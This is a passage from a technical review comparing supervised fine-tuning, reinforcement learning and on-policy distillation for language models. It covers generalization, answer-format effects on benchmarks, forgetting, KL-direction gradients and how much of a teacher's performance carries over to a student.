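The set of 10,000 solvable problems gave better general reasoning than the set of 15,000. Hou and colleagues suggest that problems beyond the model's reach may do harm. Matching the correct responses brought SFT to slightly below RL, and adding the wrong ones brought it level. The averages on general reasoning, for comparison with 43.8 after RL, were:

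| Source of the responses | One per problem | All responses matched |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| RL-trained model | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| Best mixture of the two | 40.1 | 44.4 |

In the best mixture, 70% of the responses came from the RL-trained model in the first case and 90% in the second.

The source of the demonstrations matters more than the headline claim about quantity suggests. If we take 34.9 as SFT's score, RL leads by 8.9 points. Adding more responses from Qwen3-14B closes about 20% of this gap, switching to the RL-trained model's responses, still with one per problem, closes 43%, and doing both closes 99%. Matching the data to RL's share of wrong answers may also have put Qwen3-14B at a disadvantage. RL got about 71% of its attempts wrong, so the same share of the matched dataset has to be wrong, even when a much stronger model writes the answers.

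Surprisingly, training on nearly 100,000 wrong solutions helps, perhaps because a solution that goes wrong near the end can still contain a lot of sound mathematics. Hou and colleagues had two other language models grade the reasoning in a sample of these solutions. One judged it correct or mostly correct in 91% of cases and the other in 82%. Replacing about 10,000 of the wrong solutions with new correct ones barely changed the average (43.4 instead of 43.7).

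The claim that SFT can beat RL rests on a small difference. The 90/10 mixture leads RL by 0.6 points, but each score has a standard error of about 0.4, and each setting had only one training run, so the variation between runs is unknown. The best ratio also differs between models. On a second model, Qwen3-8B-Base, the 90/10 mixture scored 41.3, RL scored 42.5, and a 50/50 mixture scored highest at 42.6. The results on both models give good support for the claim that SFT can match RL, but not for the claim that it can beat RL.

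### An RL-trained model wrote the best examples

To get these results, Hou and colleagues first had to run RL. They then trained the SFT model on the finished RL model's responses, and it almost matched that model's score, for a distillation ratio of (43.7 − 33.8) / (43.8 − 33.8), or 99%. In this report's terms, this is off-policy distillation from a same-origin teacher, with access only to the teacher's tokens. Hou and colleagues prefer to call it SFT because they control the mix of responses and test on subjects outside the training data. The experiment doesn't show that SFT can replace RL, because the best training examples came from the RL model.

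It does show that the SFT loss is no barrier to this kind of generalization. The same loss gave 34.9 with one dataset and 43.7 with another. If imitating fixed text always led to memorization, the second result would be impossible. For a developer who already has an RL-trained model, that is useful, since SFT can pass on its general reasoning to a fresh copy of the base model. For someone deciding whether to run RL in the first place, the better guide is the Qwen3-14B row, where SFT stayed 7.1 points behind RL even with all responses matched. (On Qwen3-8B-Base the corresponding gap was 2.8 points.)

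### Rare solution methods

Hou and colleagues think more responses to the same problems help in other subjects because they add variety. They had a language model label the methods in each response, which gave 138 methods, including modular arithmetic and proof by contradiction. A few methods are very common and most are rare. As the number of responses per problem rose from one to eight, more of the rare methods appeared in the data, and the trained models used them more often on two general knowledge tests, MMLU-Pro and MMLU-Pro+.

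Coverage increases partly because of how it is defined. A method counts as covered if it appears at least 100 times in a dataset, which is about 0.7% of 14,500 responses but only about 0.07% of 138,000. A bigger dataset therefore covers more methods even if the mix of methods is the same.

In a more informative experiment, Hou and colleagues built a dataset from responses that used only the more common methods, and compared it with the ordinary one. On MMLU-Pro, the model trained on the ordinary data used rare methods 550 times, 108 of them in correct responses. The model trained without rare methods used them 455 times, 40 of them in correct responses. Hou and colleagues conclude that covering rare methods causes better generalization. But the ordinary data increased the use of these methods by only a fifth, while nearly tripling the number of correct responses that used them. At the second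 model's success rate, the 95 extra uses would have produced about 8 more correct responses, not 68. Most of the improvement therefore came from a higher success rate, which the count of methods does not explain.

*Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) tests variety more directly, by training models on either diverse or similar solutions from the same pool and then putting them through an identical RL stage. On types of problem that were absent from the SFT data but included in the RL stage, the models trained on diverse solutions led by 16.9 percentage points in the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts. In one comparison, the model trained on diverse solutions solved 1,133 problems that the other missed, while the other solved only 53 that it missed. This supports the idea that variety matters as preparation for RL, but not as a substitute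 for it.

### The theorem about shallow transformers

Hou and colleagues also prove a result about a very small model. Each of L questions has K correct answers, which stand for different solution methods. Each answer has its own cue, a token that may appear in the prompt. A prompt is a random mixture of a question's cues and filler tokens, followed by a token that identifies the question.

The model has a single attention layer, which sets how much weight each token in the prompt gets. The output layer is fixed and already links every cue to the right answer and every filler token to a wrong one. Training adjusts only the attention, in one gradient step from zero. The SFT data is long-tailed, meaning each question has one common answer and many rare ones. RL maximizes the exact expected probability of giving any correct answer.

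On prompts like those in training, both methods bring the probability of a wrong answer down to at most log K / K. The OOD prompts contain only one kind of cue, so only one method works. Write p for that method's share of the SFT examples for the question. The theorem then gives:

RL: error of order 1/K³ for every method

SFT: error of order 1/K³ if p ≥ 1/log K

SFT: at most a 1/2 chance of the correct answer if p ≤ 1/K

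The SFT gradient hardly increases the attention to a rare method's cue. When that cue is the only one in the prompt, the model splits its attention evenly between the cue and filler, and the filler points to a wrong answer.

This result depends heavily on the assumptions. RL treats all methods equally because the model starts with equal attention to every cue and the reward is the same for every correct answer. A real base model has strong preferences from the start, and RL can reinforce only the methods that the model samples.

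The theorem also fits the experiments only loosely, since its condition concerns a method's share of the data and not the number of examples. Drawing eight times as many responses from the same model doesn't change the expected shares. The condition is also very demanding. Shares add up to 1, so at most log K methods can each have a share of 1/log K. With K = 1,000, the threshold is about 14%, and no more than six methods can reach it. The theorem illustrates how SFT could neglect rare methods, but it gives little reason to expect a larger dataset to fix this.

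### How much of the gap may be answer format

The scores on individual tests suggest another explanation for part of the gap. These are the results with one response per problem.

| Test | Base model | RL | SFT on the RL-trained model's responses | SFT on Qwen3-14B's responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 9.2 | 45.7 | 19.4 | 1.1 |
| MMLU-Pro+ | 21.0 | 31.8 | 13.8 | 0.8 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 10.9 | 42.9 | 33.8 | 42.1 |
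| ACPBench (planning) | 23.3 | 50.1 | 58.0 | 45.3 |
| Average of the other eight | 42.6 | 44.3 | 42.5 | 41.2 |

MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so guessing should get about 10% right. A score of 1.1 therefore suggests unreadable answers more than missing knowledge, as did the near-zero hallucination score in Huan and colleagues' experiment. The same model scored close to the base model on several other science and health tests. The score also drops abruptly as the share of Qwen3-14B responses grows, from 21.3 at 30% to 3.8 at 50% and 0.7 at 70%. The interpretation that follows is based on the table and is not a finding of Hou and colleagues.

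The base model's scores look wrong as well. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives the same base model 45.0 on MMLU-Pro and 70.4 on BIG-Bench Hard. Hou and colleagues applied a chat template to every model, including the base model, and measured 9.2 and 10.9. The test setups differ, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. Still, the RL model's 45.7 on MMLU-Pro is almost exactly the base model's score in the technical report, and its 42.9 on BIG-Bench Hard is far below the report's figure. RL may mostly have taught the model to finish with an answer that the scoring program could read.

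RL is well suited to teaching the answer format, since unreadable answers earn no reward. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that RL with a reward for correct answers also completely fixed a small Qwen model's answer format.

SFT could have spoiled the format in at least two ways. First, the model may have learned to put its final answer in a box, which a strict scoring program might not accept. Hou and colleagues trained on prompts that ask for a boxed answer, as is usual in mathematics, whereas one version of the MMLU-Pro test on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, accepts an answer only if the text contains "answer is" followed by a letter. But the RL model trained on the same prompts, so the box can't be the whole explanation. Second, a model that has learned to write very long solutions may reach its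 output limit before it answers.

By contrast, SFT raised Qwen3-14B-Base's MMLU-Pro score from 61.8 to 74.4 in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The training data were mathematics solutions from Qwen3-32B, but the MMLU-Pro prompt asked for a boxed letter and the model could write up to 32,768 tokens. Its responses averaged about 900 tokens before training, 27,000 early in training and 4,100 at the end, so a limit of a few thousand tokens would have cut many of them off. The base model is larger and newer than Qwen2.5-7B, but the result shows that SFT on another model's mathematics solutions does not always cause a sharp drop in MMLU-Pro scores.

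Format could account for much of the gap. The two MMLU-Pro tests make up about 72% of RL's lead over SFT on Qwen3-14B's responses. On the other ten tests, RL averages 44.7 and SFT 41.7, while the 70/30 mixture reaches 44.5 with only one response per problem. Format may also explain part of the benefit of matching all the responses. If matching only raised the two MMLU-Pro scores to RL's level, that would account for 3.7 of the 5.0 points gained by SFT on the RL-trained model's responses. Hou and colleagues report only averages for the matched runs, so this is a guess.

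Keeping to the expected format on unfamiliar tests makes a model more useful, but it is a much smaller achievement than transferring mathematical reasoning to law or biology.

### Longer training and better solutions

SFT can also look worse than it is when training stops too early. Ren and colleagues trained for eight passes through about 20,000 examples, and scores outside mathematics fell at first and then recovered. On a test of following instructions, the model's score fell from 64.2 to about 36 after 20 steps, then rose to about 68 after 640. After a single pass at a low learning rate, it was still at 40.5. Hou and colleagues also used a single pass at that learning rate, so their smaller SFT runs may have ended before the scores recovered.

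Hou and colleagues checked whether their larger datasets helped only because they provided more training. They repeated smaller sets of responses until the computation was about equal, and general reasoning was worse than with the full set. Ren and colleagues found the reverse when they fixed the number of training steps. Eight passes through 2,500 examples scored 59.9 on a test of graduate-level science, compared with 46.8 for one pass through 20,000. The two results may be compatible if long solutions from a different model take several passes to learn, while responses close to the model's own style take only one, but neither group tested this.

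The quality of the solutions also made a large difference. Ren and colleagues kept the mathematics problems the same and changed only the solutions. The base model scored 37.5 on a coding test. It scored 20.4 after SFT on short human-written solutions of mixed quality, 40.3 after SFT on short solutions from Qwen3-32B, and 55.1 after SFT on that model's full reasoning. Even SFT on reasoning about Countdown, an arithmetic game much like GeneralPoints, raised the base model's score to 43.8. The benefit depended on the model being trained, and the smallest, with 1.7 billion weights, gained little or got worse.

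Ren and colleagues also compared SFT with GRPO on the same base model, using the same problems and number of updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning tests, three of them outside mathematics, and the results on general abilities were mixed. They don't claim that SFT is better in general, since the total computation differed and GRPO is sensitive to the choice of reward. SFT also learned from a larger model's correct solutions, while GRPO had only the base model's own attempts.

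## What changes when a model trains on its own text

Hou and colleagues got their best SFT results from demonstrations by an RL-trained copy of the same base model. A demonstration's usefulness may therefore depend partly on how closely it resembles what the student would write itself. RL and OPD go further because they are on-policy, meaning that the current model writes the training text. The two main arguments for on-policy training are that the model practises in the states it will actually reach and that it forgets less of what it could already do.

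### How errors compound

SFT doesn't train a model to continue from its own mistakes, so one wrong step makes the next more likely to be wrong. nrehiew and Nie both give this as a reason to train on the model's own text.

Ross and colleagues' figure of T²ε mistakes describes the worst case. At each of T steps the model has a chance ε of slipping for the first time, and a model that never recovers can be wrong at every remaining step, of which there are at most T:

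expected mistakes ≤ T × ε × T = T²ε

A model that recovers immediately makes about Tε mistakes. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100 steps, that is 0.1 mistakes instead of up to 10. Language models probably fall between these two cases, since their pretraining data includes many mistakes followed by corrections.

The chance of at least one slip grows with the length of the response. If each token has a probability ε of being a slip, independent of the others, the chance over T tokens is 1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ. For ε = 0.001, that is about 10% in 100 tokens, 63% in 1,000 and nearly 100% in 10,000.

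A student can reach states quite unlike its teacher's. When Piskorz and colleagues began OPD, the students assigned the tokens in their own text an average probability of about 80%, while the teachers assigned the same tokens about 20%. Some of this gap is only a difference in style, but it also means that the students reached many states that their teachers seldom would.

### Forgetting after SFT and after RL

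In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) compared how much SFT and RL make a model forget. They took four open instruction-tuned models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and trained each on one of three tasks: following precise instructions, answering general-knowledge questions, or playing the arithmetic game Countdown. For SFT, they used answers from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, keeping only the correct ones. For RL, they used GRPO with five responses per prompt. They then tested each model on the other two tasks, on competition mathematics, and on two safety tests.

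The table gives results for the two larger models. The first number in each cell is the gain on the trained task, in percentage points, and the second is the average drop on the other tests. A negative drop is an improvement.

| Model and trained task | SFT | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, knowledge | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
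| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | 24.2 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, knowledge | 9.4 / 14.6 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 11.9 / −0.1 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

In five of the six rows, SFT lowered the model's scores on the other tests by more than it raised its score on the trained task. GRPO barely lowered the other scores, except when it trained Llama to follow instructions. Some of the drops after SFT probably happened because the model lost habits rather than knowledge. After SFT on Countdown, Llama's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended conversation, fell from 41.6% to 0.0%. That could happen if the model answered every message as though it were an arithmetic puzzle. After RL on Countdown, its win rate was 42.0%.

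REINFORCE is an older RL algorithm that multiplies each update by the raw reward, without comparing the response with others to the same prompt. When correct responses earn 1 and wrong ones earn 0, this amounts to SFT on correct responses that the model has just written. REINFORCE is therefore closer to SFT than GRPO is, so comparing it with SFT better isolates the effect of where the training text comes from. The most useful comparison is Qwen on Countdown, where the model learned the task about equally well with SFT and REINFORCE, but only SFT caused forgetting. The Llama result on Countdown is weaker evidence because REINFORCE taught that model little. Chen and colleagues also removed GRPO's KL penalty, and forgetting stayed low except when the Llama models trained on instructions.

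Training on its own text did not by itself keep a model from forgetting, however. In a variant called Self-SFT, the model wrote five responses to each prompt before training began, and the researchers ran SFT on the correct ones. After training on knowledge questions this way, Llama 1B lost 34.6 points on the other tests, compared with 28.9 after SFT on the 70B model's text. For Qwen 1.5B, the losses were 14.0 points with Self-SFT and 11.9 with SFT. But when the Qwen models wrote new responses at the start of each pass through the data, they forgot little or nothing, and they learned the trained task about as well as with ordinary SFT, or better.

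This is a little odd, because text by the starting model is as close to that model as text can be. Perhaps repeated training on the same few responses makes the model memorize their exact wording, which is harder when the responses keep changing. Generating new responses once per pass over the data was often enough, and it takes much less compute than generating them at every step.

### The solution nearest to the base model

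In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue that on-policy training causes less forgetting because it keeps the model closer to the base model. A new task usually has many perfect solutions, and they argue that on-policy RL tends to find one close to the base model, while SFT learns the one in the demonstrations, even if it is far from the base model.

Suppose a base model gives two correct answers, A and B, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, and wrong answers the remaining 0.2. In the idealized RL that Shenfeld and colleagues analyse, training removes the wrong answers and keeps A and B in proportion, at 0.75 and 0.25. If the demonstrations always contain B, SFT moves towards 0 and 1. Both models always answer correctly, but their distances from the base model are very different:

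KL(RL model ‖ base) = 0.75 · ln(0.75/0.6) + 0.25 · ln(0.25/0.2) ≈ 0.22 nats

KL(SFT model ‖ base) = 1 · ln(1/0.2) ≈ 1.61 nats

Any model that always answers correctly has a KL of at least 0.22 here. The general proof treats RL as a cycle of two repeated steps. The first discards the model's wrong responses, which gives the closest distribution that is always correct, and the second fits the model to that distribution. The proof assumes that the set of possible models has a mathematical structure that neural networks generally lack, as Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge.

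The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool calls. DeepSeek R1 wrote the mathematics demonstrations and GPT-4o wrote the chemistry ones. They ran GRPO without a KL penalty and measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks. They also trained a robot-control model to pick up a can and tested whether it could still open and close drawers. In every case, they trained many models with different settings, including the learning rate (which controls how far each update moves the weights), and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved.

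As models trained with RL improved on the new task, their scores on old tasks hardly changed. With SFT, scores on old tasks fell, most sharply in mathematics, where even small gains on the new task came with large losses on the old ones. In chemistry, SFT showed the same trade-off in models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

Shenfeld and colleagues needed hundreds of runs to find out what predicts forgetting, so they switched to a small network that labelled pictures of handwritten digits and clothes. They then trained it further on digits alone, counting any even label as correct for an even digit and any odd label as correct for an odd one, so the task had many solutions. In one SFT run, the demonstrations labelled all even digits 0 and all odd digits 1. The KL from the base model, measured only on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothes.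 The size of the weight change explained 34% to 58%, depending on how they measured it. For language models, KL explained 71%.

SFT on the correct labels closest to the base model, which can be calculated in the toy task, caused even less forgetting than RL. In another run, SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model matched RL. A model can therefore avoid forgetting without training on its own text, as long as the text it trains on is close enough to what it would have written.

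Unlike SFT, RL also learns from wrong responses, which could have explained its advantage. To test this on chemistry, Shenfeld and colleagues compared GRPO and SFT with two other methods. One was a version of REINFORCE that ignores wrong responses, and the other was SimPO, an off-policy method that contrasts right and wrong responses from other models. REINFORCE behaved like GRPO and SimPO behaved like SFT, so whether the model trained on its own text mattered more than whether it learned from wrong responses.

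KL predicts forgetting less reliably in other experiments. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 between the two across all their models, methods and tasks, so KL accounts for about 27% of the variation in forgetting. Qwen 1.5B lost only 0.9 points on other tasks after GRPO on Countdown, with a KL of 34.9, but lost 14.0 points after Self-SFT on knowledge questions, with a KL of 3.0. KL may be useful mainly for comparing methods on the same task, though there are exceptions even then. When Llama 1B was trained on knowledge questions, Self-SFT caused more forgetting than ordinary SFT despite having a lower KL (39.3 against 48.4).

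### Students of a damaged teacher

If the source of the text matters, a student that trains on its own text might avoid some of its teacher's faults. To test this, Nie deliberately damaged a teacher by training Qwen3-0.6B-Base with five passes of SFT on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, at a very high learning rate. Nie then used OPD to train a student from this teacher.

| Test | Base model | Damaged teacher | Its OPD student |
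|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.448 | 0.420 | 0.466 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.300 | 0.245 | 0.275 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.436 | 0.364 | 0.430 |

The student outscored the teacher, its only source of instruction, on all three tests. Nie's explanation is that a teacher can generate bad solutions on its own and still give useful feedback on another model's partial solution. However, the student didn't fully recover the base model's scores on TruthfulQA and MMLU. With an undamaged teacher, made by gentle SFT, the student matched the teacher on GSM8K and scored slightly lower on the other two.

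Nie also used an unusual form of OPD, in which the student wrote the beginning of a response, the teacher wrote a short continuation, and the student learned to imitate that continuation. The text was therefore partly the teacher's. When Nie used the more common form, in which the student only matches the teacher's probabilities for the next token, the GSM8K score fell to 0.040. Nie suggests that feedback on one token at a time doesn't teach a student how to finish a solution. But Thinking Machines and others have trained good students with this kind of feedback, so the low score may have more to do with Nie's setup than with the method.

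The study is very small. Nie used one model with 0.6 billion weights, one training task and a single consumer graphics card, and trained only small add-on matrices. The reported scores are all multiples of 0.002, or 0.005 for TruthfulQA, which suggests test sets of about 500 and 200 questions. If so, the student beat its teacher by 23 questions on GSM8K, 33 on MMLU and 6 on TruthfulQA. The MMLU lead is fairly convincing, but the TruthfulQA lead could easily be chance.

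nrehiew found something similar in the experiment on minimal bug fixes. An SFT teacher scored 0.286 on a general coding benchmark, and its OPD student scored 0.297. The student of an RL teacher scored 0.314, slightly below that teacher's 0.320. The first student forgot less than its teacher, but it still did worse than the student whose teacher had not forgotten anything.

### Varying the text, the KL and the learning rate separately

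Most of these comparisons change more than the source of the text. SFT and RL also differ in their signal, and often in their learning rates. Chen and colleagues' own explanation for RL's advantage has the same problem. They simulated a model as a curve with two peaks, one for old knowledge and one for the new task, and moved the second peak to a new position. Forward KL, standing in for SFT, reduced the overlap with the old peak by 0.12, while reverse KL, standing in for RL, left it largely intact. But the forward-KL version drew its data only from the new peak and used a learning rate 15 times higher. At the same rate as the reverse-KL version, it failed to learn the new peak. (With a single-peaked model the order changed, and reverse KL forgot slightly more.)

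Piskorz and colleagues used distillation to separate these factors. They had both models' probabilities for the whole vocabulary, so they could calculate the KL divergence in either direction on either model's text.

The main student was Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Its teachers were copies of Llama-3.1-8B that the researchers had first trained on the student's task, which was medical questions, science questions, or Countdown with three numbers. The researchers trained students with every combination of text source (student or teacher), KL direction and learning rate (0.00001 or 0.00005). They ran each combination with three random seeds, and each run had 150 updates of 32 responses.

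Averaged over the three tasks, the best on-policy combination got 72% of questions right and the best off-policy combination 73%. Models trained with forward KL scored between 71% and 73% with either text and either learning rate, while those trained with reverse KL ranged from 35% to 72%. The accuracies on medical questions show how the text, the KL direction and the learning rate interact.

| Text written by | KL | Low learning rate | High learning rate |
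|---|---|---|---|
| Student | Forward | 67.0% | 55.7% |
| Teacher | Forward | 68.2% | 62.8% |
| Student | Reverse | 69.3% | 59.3% |
| Teacher | Reverse | 5.7% | 46.0% |

The source of the text seems to matter enormously if we compare the two reverse-KL rows, but hardly at all if we compare only the usual pairings, reverse KL on student text and forward KL on teacher text.

Forgetting depended mainly on the learning rate. The researchers tested the students on seven benchmarks outside the training tasks, covering knowledge, coding, instruction following, social reasoning and safety. At the low learning rate, the average score changed by at most 1.3 points. At the high rate, it dropped by 11.2 to 14.0 points. Training on student text did not reduce forgetting at either rate. When the researchers tried six learning rates on Countdown, the students that trained on teacher text forgot slightly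 less in nearly every comparison. Learning the task did not require forgetting, since forward KL at the low rate learned the task well and forgot little.

Piskorz and colleagues repeated the experiments with Qwen2.5-1.5B, with a KL estimated from single sampled tokens, and without the usual limit on the size of each update. The learning rate remained the main influence on forgetting in each case. On Qwen at the high learning rate, training on text that leaned towards the student's preferences made forgetting worse.

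The learning rate also seems to explain another supposed benefit of on-policy training, that it changes fewer of the model's weights. About 85% to 90% of the weights barely moved at the low rate, compared with 52% to 60% at the high rate, and the source of the text made much less difference. Shenfeld and colleagues had already found that weights stayed unchanged in their own RL runs because the number format rounded away very small updates. When they used a more precise format, the effect disappeared and the models were just as good.

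### Why reverse KL depends on the student's text

The explanation lies in how each KL changes the scores that the model gives to tokens before the softmax. Write π_S(v) for the student's probability for token v and π_T(v) for the teacher's. The gradients with respect to the score of v are:

forward KL: π_S(v) − π_T(v)

reverse KL: π_S(v) · [ln(π_S(v)/π_T(v)) − reverse KL in this state]

Training lowers a token's score if the gradient is positive and raises it if negative. The forward gradient is the difference between the student's and teacher's probabilities for the token, so it lies between −1 and 1 and is zero only where the two agree. The reverse gradient has the student's probability as a factor, so it is close to zero for tokens the student is very unlikely to produce. It also contains a logarithm that can grow without limit as the teacher's probability for a token approaches zero.

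In a state with only two possible tokens, the gradients for the second token work out as follows.

| Student's probabilities | Teacher's probabilities | Forward gradient | Reverse gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99, 0.01 | 0.5, 0.5 | −0.49 | −0.05 |
| 0.9999, 0.0001 | 0.5, 0.5 | −0.50 | −0.0009 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.49 | 1.15 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.999999, 0.000001 | 0.50 | 3.45 |

In the first two rows, the teacher would often write a token to which the student gives a low probability. Forward KL strongly raises the student's probability for that token, while reverse KL barely changes it. This is common early in training on teacher text, because the text contains many tokens that the student would not have written. The student therefore learns little from those tokens under reverse KL.

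Reverse KL is good at suppressing tokens to which the student gives high probability and the teacher gives low probability, as in the last two rows. These corrections are most useful in the states where the student will make its mistakes, which appear in student text but may never appear in teacher text. Forward KL depends less on student text because it gives a clear signal wherever the two models disagree.

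Piskorz and colleagues also prove that switching between two sources of text can change the average forward-KL update by at most an amount proportional to how much the sources differ. Reverse KL has no such limit, because even a few responses that reach a state like the one in the last row can change the update a lot. The proof covers a single update, so it doesn't guarantee that two full training runs will produce the same model.

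To test the idea, they mixed the two models' probabilities when generating text:

log π_λ(v) = ((1 + λ)/2) · log π_S(v) + ((1 − λ)/2) · log π_T(v) + constant

The text comes from the teacher at λ = −1 and from the student at λ = 1, and values outside this range exaggerate one model's preferences. On Countdown, forward KL stayed above 80% accuracy for all λ from −2 to 2, and its accuracy varied by only 5.2 points at the low learning rate. Reverse KL at the low learning rate did well on text weighted towards the student and got worse as the text moved towards the teacher.

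Reverse KL does not always need student text. The teacher normally sampled its text at a low temperature, which makes it choose the most likely tokens more often. Raising the temperature increased accuracy on medical questions after training with reverse KL on teacher text, from 5.7% to 27.0% at the low learning rate and from 46.0% to 60.3% at the high one. The 60.3% is about as good as reverse KL on student text at the high rate.

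Training with forward KL on student text also went through an odd phase that the final scores don't show. On science questions, between about 10 and 20 updates, much of the students' text was close to random. The teacher did not strongly favor any continuation of such text, so its predictions matched the student's and the KL was low. The beginnings of the responses improved first, which gave the teacher more sensible text to base its later predictions on, and the improvement gradually spread to the later tokens.

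The source of the text can also affect which of the teacher's behaviors the student learns. In one experiment, Piskorz and colleagues told the teacher to reason in Spanish. Students learned to answer in Spanish under every combination of loss and text source except reverse KL on student text. Piskorz and colleagues suggest that when a student has begun in English, a teacher told to use Spanish still assigns reasonable probability to an English continuation. Reverse KL doesn't penalize the student for leaving out the Spanish alternative.

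### Harder problems and other uses of the student's samples

Training on student text did have a clear advantage on harder problems. Piskorz and colleagues trained students on Countdown with three numbers and tested them with four, which greatly increases the number of possible equations. After training at the low learning rate, students trained on their own text scored 10 to 15% higher than those trained on the teacher's, with both KL directions. Unlike the results on forgetting, this result concerns new ability outside the training range. It fits the argument about compounding errors, since a harder problem offers more chances to go wrong and a student trained on its own attempts has more practice at continuing from them.

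The advantage did not reliably last when RL followed. Each student trained with RL for 300 steps on Countdown with four numbers. Students that had trained with reverse KL at the low learning rate improved quickly and then collapsed. The students with the highest final rewards had trained on teacher text, with either forward KL at the low rate or reverse KL at the high rate, even though their rewards had started near zero. These rewards come from the training problems, not a separate test, but they suggest that the best student before RL is not necessarily the best starting point for it.

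*On-Policy Distillation Meets Off-Policy GRPO* (Prabhakar, Pan and Ankisettipalli, 2026) gives stronger evidence for training on the student's own samples. The student was a reranker, a model that sorts documents by how well they answer a request. It had about 1 billion weights, and a larger teacher supplied the reward for each ranking. On 11 search tasks outside the training data, the student scored 0.7356 out of 1 when it learned from rankings that the teacher had sampled, and 0.7670 when it learned from its own. The 95% confidence intervals don't overlap, but they account only for the choice of test queries, and the researchers ran most of the variants only once.

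Compounding errors can't explain this result. The reranker scores each document, and the scores determine the ranking, so one choice does not change the input for the next. The benefit also depended on the type of signal. When the student matched the teacher's probabilities on its own rankings, which is closer to ordinary OPD, it scored only 0.7386.

### How far the two sides conflict

Piskorz and colleagues show that a model can avoid forgetting without training on student text, and that student text doesn't prevent forgetting when the learning rate is too high. Their results don't account for the gap between SFT and RL, because Shenfeld and colleagues tried a range of learning rates for both methods and still found that RL had the better trade-off. Chen and colleagues list a learning rate of 0.000005 for their 7B and 8B models, half of Piskorz and colleagues' low rate, and Llama 8B still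 lost 38.5 points after roughly 190 updates of SFT on knowledge questions. Learning rates for models of different sizes aren't strictly comparable, but careless tuning probably doesn't explain the loss. Chen and colleagues also found that a lower rate reduced forgetting in SFT but left the model worse at the new task, even with more passes through the data.

One possible reason for the difference is the source of the off-policy text. Piskorz and colleagues used teachers from the student's own model family, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues ran SFT on text from R1 and GPT-4o. If forgetting depends on distance from the base model, a related teacher's text might already be close enough. This would fit the finding that SFT on an RL-trained model's outputs causes little forgetting. But it doesn't fully explain the difference, since Piskorz and colleagues' teachers had learned partly from GPT-5's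 demonstrations for at least two of the tasks, and initially gave the students' text a low probability. The training signal could also matter, because a teacher's full probabilities contain more information than a single demonstrated token. Yet forgetting still followed the learning rate when the researchers replaced the full probabilities with single sampled tokens, so the signal is probably not the main reason either.

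The low-rate forward-KL runs on teacher text are the most useful result for someone choosing a method. They take less compute than OPD because the same teacher text can be reused across runs, and they gave the same accuracy with hardly any forgetting. Any claim that OPD improves retention should be tested against such a run. Student text looks more worthwhile if the loss is reverse KL or if the model will face harder problems than those in training.

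These conclusions come from experiments with small students and mostly short answers. Piskorz and colleagues used students with at most 1.5 billion weights, and the Llama teachers' answers averaged between 94 and 135 tokens. With an error rate of 0.001 per token, most answers of that length would contain no errors, leaving few chances for errors to compound. The researchers also ran one test with longer solutions, in which a mathematics teacher's answers averaged 622 tokens. At the same error rate, an answer of that length would have a 46% chance of containing at least one error.

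Reverse KL on student text did best in that test, raising accuracy on competition problems from 53.1% to 59.0%. The researchers ran each combination only once and picked each run's best checkpoint using the same test, so they treat the advantage as suggestive. Forgetting still depended mainly on the learning rate. For reasoning models and tool-using agents, which can write tens of thousands of tokens in one task, the argument from compounding errors is much stronger than these experiments could measure.

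## How much of a teacher's performance on new tasks reaches the student

On-policy distillation trains a student to copy a teacher, so the student's performance outside the training data depends on how well the teacher does there and how much of that ability carries over. These two factors are easiest to separate when the teacher was made by training the student's own base model with reinforcement learning, because the teacher and student then start from the same score. Wang and colleagues tested this setup on a very small model and then on Qwen3-8B.

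### From longer arithmetic problems to competition mathematics

The researchers trained the small model, which had about 100 million weights, from scratch, so they knew every kind of problem in its training data. They then produced the teacher by training this model with RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations. The student started from the same pretrained model and trained on the same kind of problems, with the teacher's scores in place of the reward. The distillation ratio (the student's gain over the base model as a share of the teacher's) was 93% to 96% on problems of those lengths and 76% to 86% on problems with 15 to 17 operations, which neither model had been trained on. The student therefore missed roughly a fifth of the teacher's gain on longer problems, a shortfall that its scores on the training range would not have revealed.

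Training could degrade Qwen3-8B much more, because it is a finished reasoning model that already gets about 66% on AIME 2025, a hard mathematics competition for school students. Wang and colleagues trained three RL teachers from it, each on a different set of mathematics problems, and then used OPD to train a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B from each teacher. They also tried a larger teacher, Qwen3-32B, and mixtures of the datasets. In multi-teacher OPD, each prompt goes to the teacher for its dataset, while mixed RL trains one model on all the datasets at once. The last column averages three competition tests.

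| Training | In-distribution score, as a share of the teacher's | Change from the base model on harder tests (points) |
|---|---|---|
| RL (the teachers) | – | −11.43 |
| OPD from the RL teachers | 97.10% | −8.56 |
| OPD from Qwen3-32B | 99.34% | −2.96 |
| Mixed RL | – | −15.73 |
| Multi-teacher OPD | – | −11.18 |

The percentages in the middle column are high partly because the student was already good at GSM8K. Qwen3-8B scored 83.4 there before any of this training, which is at least 83% of any teacher's score.

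The first two losses give the misleading ratio of 75% mentioned earlier. This is close to the small model's ratio on the longest problems, although the latter was a share of a gain.

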